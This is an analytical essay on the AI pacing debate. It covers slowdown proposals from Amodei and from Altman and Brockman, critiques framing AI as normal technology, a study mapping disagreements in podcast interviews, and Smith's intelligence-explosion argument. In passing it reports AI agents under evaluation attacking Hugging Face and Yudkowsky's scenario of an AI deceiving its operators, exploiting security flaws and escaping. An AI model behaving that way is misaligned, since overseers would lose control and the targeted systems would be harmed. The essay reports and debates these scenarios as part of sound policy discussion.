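Amodei mainly wants time for safety research to catch up. In their proposal for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman argue that this might not be enough, because people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want limits on AI relative to human capability, which could rise as people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do.

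OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Perplexity also seems a poor measure of how far an AI exceeds people at planning or persuasion. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Amodei's plan is much more specific about enforcement, although he too leaves the capability thresholds to be worked out.

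Altman says that supporting limits does not come naturally to him because he loves technological acceleration, NDTV Profit reported. Rao, who supports pacing as an accelerationist, sees less of a conflict. He argues that a slowdown would be faster in the end, but that depends on how likely and how damaging the setbacks are. Suppose that pacing delays development by one year, and that without it there is a 20% chance of a disaster after which governments ban further development for ten years. The expected delay without pacing is two years. If pacing cuts the chance of the disaster to 5%, the expected delay falls to a year and a half, including the year added by pacing. But if the chance was only 5% without pacing, someone who cares only about speed should reject it.

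### Disputes among supporters

| | What would happen | Who would impose it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | A halt of at least six months in training beyond GPT-4 | Companies, or governments if companies did not act | Worldwide |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A temporary halt and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Congress | United States |
| Amodei | Slower progress | Congress, with voluntary steps in the meantime | Democracies, and China if possible |
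| Altman and Brockman | Limits on capability that rise over time | Laboratories, by agreement | Not specified |

The choice between pacing and a halt depends partly on whether companies can build superintelligence safely. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by calling again for a ban on “AI too powerful for humans to control”, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). Amodei thinks developers can keep control if they make the right choices.

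Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, he opposes a pause only because he expects others to ignore it. If he would not, as Mowshowitz suspects, then his belief that AI can be safe and his view of its benefits must be enough by themselves for him to reject a pause. Amodei's answer also depends on how much risk he considers acceptable, since someone who shared his estimate of the risks might still find them too high.

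Supporters of a slowdown who disagree about whether limits should be voluntary or legal mostly disagree about how companies will behave. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This is a good argument for shared standards, and also for having outsiders check that laboratories follow them.

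Whether one country should slow down alone depends on forecasts about its rivals. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Four 90-day waits could use up almost all of a 12-month lead if China did not slow down too. Amodei therefore supports three bills to tighten export controls, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei says and the problem is manageable. Grace points out that if only fear of China stops the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down. The disagreement is also about values, because people differ on how much extra risk of catastrophe they would accept to keep an authoritarian state from leading in AI.

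Mowshowitz also thinks several of Amodei's proposals are too weak to achieve Amodei's own aims. He supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a determined company could not game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it actually uses. The major laboratories already test their models, so he wants to know what would happen when a model does badly. The power to block a model is a partial answer, but its strength would depend on what regulators count as an unacceptable risk. He adds that laboratories have not given their embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. These are causal claims about whether the rules would work, and someone who rejected Mowshowitz's pessimism about superintelligence could still accept them.

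### The charge of self-interest

Critics of Amodei often say that his proposals would benefit his own company. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, 11 days before he published the second essay. They were up more than 10% in trading on the day it appeared. Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. The blog also points out that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month in training a new model, and that people outside the company cannot check the dates. Anthropic released new versions of two models ten days before its shares were listed.

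Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also worries that the leading laboratories would end up writing the rules. He complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Hot Air alleges that Anthropic and people close to it control the organisations that would act as outside evaluators. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that an expensive race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch.

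OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. Altman and Brockman want shared standards partly so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, and they propose a measure of capability that OpenAI calculates with its internal code.

Some evidence supports the other side. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. By Amodei's own estimate, the company probably gave up a significant part of its lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. Grace and Lovely, who do not run AI companies, also argue that people can choose to slow AI.

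Even if Amodei's motives were entirely commercial, his argument could still be right. Who profits from a slowdown does not affect whether AI agents could soon take over large parts of the internet, or whether a 90-day wait would help people keep control of the next model. The same applies to the arguments of those who oppose a slowdown, such as Kumar.

A person's interests matter when others have to take that person's word. Anthropic says no safety incident caused its training delay, and outsiders have good reason to want an independent check before relying on this. The suspicion that a law would favour incumbents is also a good reason to change the law's details, for example by preventing companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators. A legislator could accept all the evidence about Anthropic's interests and still vote for a waiting period, provided that somebody independent enforced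 it.

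## The arguments that frontier pace is the wrong question

Some critics think choices about how to use AI matter more than the speed of the frontier. For example, making a company wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would not determine whether a bank uses that model to help its staff or to replace them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can change society only as fast as people and institutions adapt to it, so progress in the laboratories matters less than both sides of the pacing debate suppose. Others, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, are more concerned with which kinds of AI people build and who controls them.

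### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI “normal” because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its effects to take decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation. A reader can accept one part without the others, for example by expecting AI to spread slowly but still wanting governments to treat it as exceptionally dangerous.

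They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages, which Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates with software:

1. Invention: researchers develop methods with new capabilities, such as large language models, which produce text and computer code.
2. Product development: companies turn the methods into something people can use, such as a code editor with AI built in.
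3. Adoption: individuals start using the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. Institutional change: organisations, laws and habits adapt, perhaps until people expect software tailored to each of them.

Product development is slow where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through repeated testing, because each round on real roads had to be safe. The chess program AlphaZero went through a similar cycle by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in a few hours.

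Institutional change can take even longer. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 15 years. A breakthrough that made invention instantaneous would cut the time to full effect only from 25 years to 23. This reasoning fails if AI also shortens the later stages, which AI companies are trying to do. Mint reports that Anthropic has launched a joint venture called Ode that puts its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits, such as laws, safety testing and knowledge that nobody has written down, lie outside the AI system, so a better model cannot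 remove them. This reply is stronger for laws than for unwritten knowledge. A better model cannot change the law on medical devices, but it might learn a company's unwritten routines faster.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and harms come from the use of AI, so they want governments to focus on that. Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

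Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, or fraud by deceptive email, to explain the difference. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a developer cannot reliably make its model refuse only the fraudsters. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that relying on a few tightly controlled models creates its own danger, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit every product that uses it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

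Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the best policy for normal AI could be the wrong one for superintelligence. Research funding, whistleblower protection and early warning systems would help in either case. Open-weight releases would give defenders better tools and prevent a few companies from dominating, but they could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously supporting open releases for now while preparing to change course.

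Their opposition to licensing also rests on a value judgment. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks a government may act on a 5% chance of catastrophe, even if much of the public doubts it, disagrees with them about legitimacy, and better data on adoption would not resolve that disagreement.

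### What they have revised and defended

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* and published a guide to the essay in it. They wrote that they should have recommended resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They had attributed the impression that AI is spreading fast to a cognitive bias, but now thought it had a real cause, because new features reach users instantly and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They still believed that actual use was growing slowly.

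The guide says the framework would still hold even if AI began to improve itself, although the authors concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) gave this possibility more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds “unless and until” there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

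Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a discontinuity is close. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 in which they argue from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are not much evidence about a fast-moving field. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a non-profit laboratory, and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which society needs evidence.

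The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he concludes that its dangers to computer security and biosecurity justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. They responded the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They grant that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their case on misuse rests on a separate claim, that society can prepare well enough for defenders to keep up with attackers. Slow effects on employment, which Thompson accepts, are not evidence for this claim.

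Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument partly on earlier security tools. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws better than unaided people can. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions were painful and that AI puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they think restricting models would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

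A few extra months could still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They therefore disagree with supporters of pacing partly about how much time a restriction would gain and whether that time is worth the loss of freedom.

### The case for direction

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson reject the assumption that workers automatically gain when technology makes companies more productive. A company hires another person if that person would add more than they cost. A machine can raise average output per worker without raising what another worker would add. They illustrate this with an old joke about a factory that employs only a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker would be enormous, but the owner would have no reason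 to hire a second man.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers do better when technology makes them more useful or creates new tasks for them, and when they have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. In early industrial Britain, output per worker rose for decades before ordinary wages rose much. The two want governments to stop taxing labour more heavily than equipment, strengthen workers' organisations, break up the largest technology companies and support research on tools that complement people.

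A hypothetical bank has 100 customer-service staff, who each answer 40 queries a day. The bank buys access to a new model. It could use the model as a chatbot to answer three quarters of the 4,000 daily queries and keep 25 staff for the rest, or it could have the model find records and draft replies so that each employee answers 60 queries a day. The model and its release date are the same either way, and delaying the release by six months would only postpone the choice.

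Helping the staff would not automatically save their jobs, since the bank would need only 67 people to answer the same number of queries. The bank would keep all 100 only if it gave them more to do, such as helping customers recover from fraud. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore give new tasks as much weight as better tools.

Pace can still affect whether AI companies sell tools that replace workers or tools that help them. Mint argues that replacing jobs brings in revenue faster than redesigning work, which takes more time and thought, and that the huge cost of training models puts AI companies under pressure to earn revenue soon. If so, a slower race might make it easier to sell tools that help staff.

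The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, is more concerned with corporate power. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argues that a few companies control the computing power, data and customer access that AI depends on, and use that control to shape workplaces and public services. AI Now cares less about whether a chatbot is useful than about whether its owner should have so much unaccountable power. It wants workers and communities to be able to refuse AI, and it wants regulators not to rely on companies' assurances.

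Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) makes a similar argument about deployment. The Luddites were skilled British textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. The essay says they objected to losing control of their livelihoods to a few owners backed by the state, not to technology itself. It accepts that safety protocols and transparency rules for developers are necessary, but also calls for rules on how employers monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers.

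In “My techno-optimism” (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed “d/acc”, which stands mainly for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he takes seriously the risk that a superintelligence could take over. But he also fears that a government or company could use the fight against that risk to gain dangerous power.

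| | Main empirical claim | Main value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Institutions limit the speed of change | Restrictions on freedom need reasons that most people can accept |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | Policy can steer companies towards technology that creates tasks for workers | Workers should share the gains |
| AI Now and Brookings | A few companies largely decide how AI spreads | The people affected should have a say, even at some cost in speed |
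| Buterin | Developers can advance defence faster than attack | Safety should not depend on concentrating power |

Whether anyone can steer the direction of AI separately from its pace is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by technology. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think competition will eventually force companies to replace workers, whatever governments prefer. The bank's choice also shows that a developer of general models cannot fully determine how customers will use them. Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that taxes and labour laws affect the customer's choice as well. Buterin's plan has a similar problem, because a model that finds flaws in software can help both the software's owner and an intruder.

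Even if steering worked, people would disagree about where to steer. The bank's customers might prefer cheap, instant answers from a chatbot, and its shareholders might prefer lower costs. Someone who wants to protect the staff has to decide how much the customers and shareholders should give up.

### If capability outruns institutions

Supporters of a slowdown can agree that direction matters but reply that nobody can steer AI if it changes faster than legislatures, courts and unions can act. A union might spend two years negotiating rules for a chatbot that the employer has already replaced. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* also argues that work on governance and alignment is urgent.

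AI can also cause harm before it is adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated at OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. But better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, so the incident is compatible with a policy of resilience.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor addressed the possibility that adoption could outrun regulators. They wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and that the adoption rate was a key measure to watch. This is a reasonable answer about products, though new evidence could overturn it. On misuse, they propose strengthening defences now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because these measures help regardless of which model comes next.

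Some rules on direction can also outlast any model. A law that requires a human official to decide benefit claims does not need rewriting when the software improves. But it would do little about a system that escaped its developer's control. Buterin addressed this risk in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He therefore treats control over pace as a last resort in case efforts to direct AI fail.

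### Present harms and future risks

Researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as biased decisions and exploitative labour, have often clashed with those who worry about future catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing.

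This is partly a dispute about priorities. Two people can agree that an unfair welfare algorithm harms people today and that a future system might kill millions, but disagree about which deserves a legislature's limited time. One may think society owes most to identifiable victims, and the other may give more weight to the number of people at risk.

They may also disagree about the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could help to find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They say that if AI is normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. That ranking could change if the forecast that AI will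 be normal technology proved wrong.

Whether concern about the future crowds out concern about the present is another empirical question. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less worried about its immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public concern, and funders and legislators with limited money and time may still have to choose between the two.

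“Normal technology” does not belong clearly to either side of this dispute. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and environmental damage. Watters (2026) rejects the label itself in *Refusing “Normal Technology”*, a talk on AI in education. A teacher who wants to keep AI out of the classroom might reasonably worry that calling AI normal suggests it belongs there.

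The two groups agree on many policies. Gebru and her co-authors supported the pause letter's call for ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and both groups object to leaving major decisions to technology executives. Narayanan and Kapoor, who in 2025 were preparing a joint statement with the team behind the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action on any of these.

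Open-weight models are harder to agree on. Someone who mainly fears corporate power may want them widely available, while someone who mainly fears an uncontrollable system may want to ban the most capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, because measures that reduce one danger can worsen the other.

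## Sorting an argument into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values

Two people may disagree about open-weight models because they expect different dangers, or because they rank the same dangers differently. One way to find out which is to write down every premise behind each conclusion, label it by kind, and look for the points where the arguments contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues did this for hundreds of podcast interviews, using language models for most of the reading. Anyone can do the same by hand for a single argument. Two further tests help, one to identify disputes about words and the other to find a question whose answer would change both people's minds.

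### How Koçak and colleagues map a disagreement

The interviews come from the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which guests often talk for two or three hours. Koçak and colleagues used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that they could not obtain. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, work separately on the same task. A third, GPT-4.1, compares their answers with the source material and makes the final decision. The models first summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and then work through five steps:

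1. Extraction: they list each conclusion the guest reaches and the premises that support it, and record how the premises fit together.
2. Unstated premises: they assume that the guest means to be coherent and add whatever the argument needs. Yampolskiy, for example, says that guaranteeing permanent AI safety would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. This supports his pessimism only if nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, so the models add that premise.
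3. Labelling: they assign each premise to one of the study's five kinds.
4. Pairing: they sort conclusions by topic and by whether they are optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. They then pair every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic by a different speaker, and drop the pair if one person could consistently hold both conclusions.
5. Roots: they list the claims on which each remaining pair conflicts. If a conflict would disappear once the speakers settled another one, it is derivative. If it would remain, it is a root.

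The check in the fourth step removes many apparent disagreements. The paired conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of cases on existential risk, but in only 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. For example, one person may expect AI to create many new jobs while another fears that truck drivers will lose theirs, and both can be right.

The models found seven conflicts between LeCun and Yampolskiy and classed three as roots. These are whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for people to make it safe along the way, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether humanity's record of inventing countermeasures helps predict how it would handle a disaster that allows no second chance. The models classed the other four conflicts as consequences of the first root. In one of these four, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades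 by improving it, while Yampolskiy compares permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine.

That classification is debatable, because someone could agree with LeCun that superintelligence will arrive gradually and also with Yampolskiy that nobody can verify a system that keeps rewriting itself. The four conflicts seem to depend on the first root mainly because the models' description of it combines two questions, how gradual progress will be and whether people can manage it. A person doing the analysis by hand would probably treat these separately.

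### Where the guests disagreed

The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. A typical argument had five premises, and about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise the guest had not stated. Koçak and colleagues then compared opposing arguments in three debates. The table gives the average share of root disagreements of each kind, weighting every pair of arguments equally.

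| Kind of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

On existential risk, the guests disagreed mostly about what would happen and why. About two thirds of the roots were causal claims or forecasts. Facts made up nearly 39% of the premises in these arguments but only 19% of the roots, so the guests cited many facts that their opponents did not dispute.

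Forecasts made up almost half of the roots in the debate on jobs. The economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, for instance, disagreed about whether software could already replace many routine jobs and whether displacement would speed up. Researchers can measure the present effect on employment, and later events will at least partly settle the forecast.

Values mattered more in the debate on relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, said 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he valued real human interaction and was concerned about AI personas on dating platforms. The models found three conflicts between Kuyda's and Huberman's views, all about values. Better data on loneliness would not settle whether a machine's company is as valuable as a person's.

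In the arguments about relationships, evaluations made up 29.6% of the roots, but they also made up 25.7% of the premises, so their share of the roots is only slightly higher than one would expect. The sample was small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the excess was not statistically significant. The guests who discussed relationships talked about values more than the others did, but it is unclear whether values caused an unusual amount of disagreement for how often they came up.

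An earlier version of the study by Koçak and colleagues covered only existential risk and jobs, and reported no significant disagreement on moral values in either debate. Whether AI disputes seem to be about values therefore depends partly on which disputes a researcher picks. Mowshowitz claims in *The Three AI Pills* that “sincere disagreements about AI are usually disagreements about future AI capabilities”. The results on jobs fit this fairly well. On existential risk, causal claims outnumbered forecasts, but some of the causal claims are also about future AI, such as claims about whether better AI systems are easier to control.

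### How much the study reveals about pace

Koçak and colleagues studied opinions about risks, and opinions about policy may well divide people differently. The conclusion that nobody can control a superintelligence is an empirical claim, so it is not surprising that disputes about it are mostly over causes and forecasts. The conclusion that Congress should slow AI needs at least one value judgment. Dalio's conclusion was also about what to do, since he argued that society must treat the effects of automation as an emergency and make a serious plan. Two of the four roots of his disagreement with Altman were evaluative, which offers some support for the idea that policy opinions divide people differently.

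The pace at which companies develop and deploy AI was the most common topic in the interviews, with 427 of the 3,215 topic labels, but the researchers did not pair the arguments about it. Values might cause a larger share of the disagreement about pace than of the disagreement about existential risk.

Unstated values are another difficulty. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluations unstated, compared with about 9% of their facts. The models add only the missing evaluations that an argument needs to make sense. In an argument about extinction, that may be only the premise that extinction is terrible, which nearly everyone accepts. People who disagree about pace often disagree about how much risk of extinction to accept in return for earlier cures, and a guest may never have to address this. Koçak and colleagues reply that a months-long adversarial collaboration between forecasters also found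 that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, even though unstated values had more chance to be stated there.

The models can also make mistakes. Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries, and both accepted 196 of the 200 without reservation. This is reassuring about the extraction, but the students worked from summaries that models had written, and their check did not cover the later search for conflicts and roots. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict about 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its kind in about 85% of cases. Labelling errors could explain a gap of a few percentage points between two kinds of disagreement, but they are much less likely to explain the gap between causal disagreements (40%) and evaluative ones (11%).

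A single host chose all the guests, and they may not argue as legislators or the public do. Most of the paired guests never debated each other, and some spoke years apart. Dalio's interview came before the release of ChatGPT and Altman's came after it. Huberman was talking about dating, so he might have welcomed Kuyda's product for people with nobody to talk to. Counting disagreements does not show which of them matters most to a speaker, because one value could determine a person's conclusion even if ten causal claims were also in dispute.

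### Barring the disputed word

In “Verbal Disputes” (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for whether people disagree only about words. They stop using the disputed word and try to restate their disagreement without it. If they still disagree about a sentence that was part of the original dispute, the disagreement is at least partly substantive. If they find no such sentence, it was probably only about words.

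Chalmers discusses an example from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they drop "goes round", they can agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and that he never gets behind its back, which leaves them nothing to dispute.

The same test works on "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and on "superintelligence". In July 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AGI or artificial superintelligence "is certainly here". Four months later Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that there was a substantial chance someone would develop superintelligence in 2027. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when the disputed words are replaced with what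 each writer means by them. Smith means that AI can solve open problems in mathematics and that people are running out of mental tasks they still do better, while Mowshowitz means a system that could fully automate AI research, or even do every digital task. Both could agree that AI already does what Smith describes but not yet what Mowshowitz describes.

Some of their disagreement would probably remain. Smith was struck by how little daily life had changed, while Mowshowitz thinks it is possible, though unlikely, that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. Mowshowitz's claim is a forecast, and rewording it would not make it less alarming or more likely.

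“Inevitable” also needs to be replaced with a more specific claim. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that “superintelligence is arriving” but also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The two statements are consistent because Wang apparently expects superintelligence if companies stay on what he calls the default path, and thinks they could act differently. A determinist would say that it will arrive even if they try to prevent it. Wang and the determinist therefore disagree about whether companies and governments could change course, which is an empirical question.

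The term “recursive self-improvement” causes similar confusion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that people use it for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself without them. He says AI is already helping to improve itself, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Someone who says recursive self-improvement has begun and someone who says it is not close could both accept his account.

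The test works less well on very basic words, and Chalmers suggests that "ought" may be one of them. Two people might agree on every effect of a slowdown but disagree about whether society ought to accept the delay, and have no other way to state their disagreement. This does not make their dispute merely verbal, since it may be a disagreement about values that they cannot break down any further.

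### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a US non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a technique called double crux for two people who want to resolve a disagreement. Each person looks for the cruxes behind their own view, and then they try to find one they share. A shared crux is a question that they answer differently and whose answer would change either person's conclusion. They discuss that question instead of the original one, and if it is still too vague to investigate, they look for the cruxes behind it.

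In the earlier hypothetical vote on a two-year slowdown, Adams and Clark would both accept a risk of up to 1%, so their double crux is whether the risk exceeds that. Adams and Baker already make the same forecast, so they have no double crux about the size of the risk and would have to discuss how much risk is acceptable.

People may also judge factual questions by different standards. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* suggests four deeper sources of disagreement: whether a chain of reasoning is enough without an empirical demonstration, whether to rely on broad historical comparisons or on the details of AI, how far to defer to experts, and how much risk to tolerate. These are one doctoral researcher's impressions, not the findings of a study.

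Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five kinds of premise do not separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about what would justify a belief about AI. One pair in the podcast study illustrates this limitation. Andreessen calls the arguments for existential risk untestable speculation, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which an AI deceives its operators, finds security flaws and escapes. The models identified the testability of such arguments as one of the two roots of the pair's disagreement. Andreessen and Yudkowsky would probably have to agree on what counts as evidence before a search for double cruxes could make much progress.

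### Smith's argument that pacing only postpones the explosion

In November 2026 Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that pacing could not deal with an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it is almost godlike. He thinks an explosion will happen if it is possible. Halving the rate of progress might postpone it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. People could spend the extra time with their loved ones, but he calls the gain "small potatoes", especially for anyone who thinks the explosion would be a catastrophe.

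His dates follow from the fact that halving the speed doubles the remaining wait. The delay is therefore as long as the wait would have been, so this kind of pacing gains the least time when the explosion is closest. The argument has seven main premises:

| Premise | Kind | If only this premise were false |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion is a nearly instant leap once AI passes some threshold | Definition | Safety researchers might have time to respond during it |
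| AI capabilities are improving fast and steadily | Fact | The dates would change but the reasoning would not |
| If there is such a threshold, AI will reach it | Forecast | There would be no explosion to postpone |
| Half speed would delay the explosion by about two to five years | Causal claim | The delay would be worth more or less, depending on its length |
| Nobody could bring about a complete halt | Causal claim | A halt could prevent the explosion, but pacing would still only postpone it |
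| Alignment research cannot make an explosion safe | Causal claim | Pacing could help to prevent a catastrophe |
| A delay of a few years matters little | Evaluation | Pacing would have some value even if it only postponed a catastrophe |

The conclusion depends most on the premise about alignment research. Suppose five more years of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophic explosion from 40% to 20%. Pacing would then halve the danger even if Smith is right about the threshold, the dates and the impossibility of a halt. He could also keep his view that a few years of ordinary life are worth little, because the main benefit of the delay would be a safer explosion.

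Smith defends the premise by arguing that alignment research could not keep up with a sudden explosion, and that the superintelligent AI would then decide on its own alignment. This may be true of research done during an explosion, but pacing adds years of research before it. The goals a system starts with may also affect what it decides as it improves itself. Vinge, whom Smith cites on the impossibility of a halt, thought people could influence those initial conditions.

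Smith's argument also depends on an unstated premise, that nothing else people did with the extra years would help much either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes this, arguing that some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI and reforms to slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. These measures would probably achieve little if the resulting AI obeyed nobody, so they do not replace alignment. They matter most if the AI does what its owners want and the danger is that a few people control it.

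A person could also accept all of Smith's factual premises and reject only his evaluation. Grace thinks that even a year or two of delay would be worth a lot. If a doctor could give a patient with five years to live another five, few people would call the gain small. Slower progress would also delay cures and other benefits, so this objection does not settle whether pacing is worthwhile. But it shows that Smith's conclusion depends partly on a value judgment and not only on forecasts about AI.

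The definition also contains a forecast that the leap would be nearly instant. Chalmers's test is to drop the phrase “intelligence explosion” and ask how long AI would take to go from matching the best human researchers to being beyond anyone's control. A few days would make Smith's pessimism about alignment research easy to understand, while a year or two would give researchers and governments some time to act. If companies obeyed Amodei's proposed waiting period, it might also lengthen each step after the threshold, so pacing could slow the explosion itself as well as the approach to it. Smith's use of the phrase varies. In July he wrote that little had changed “since we entered the intelligence explosion”.

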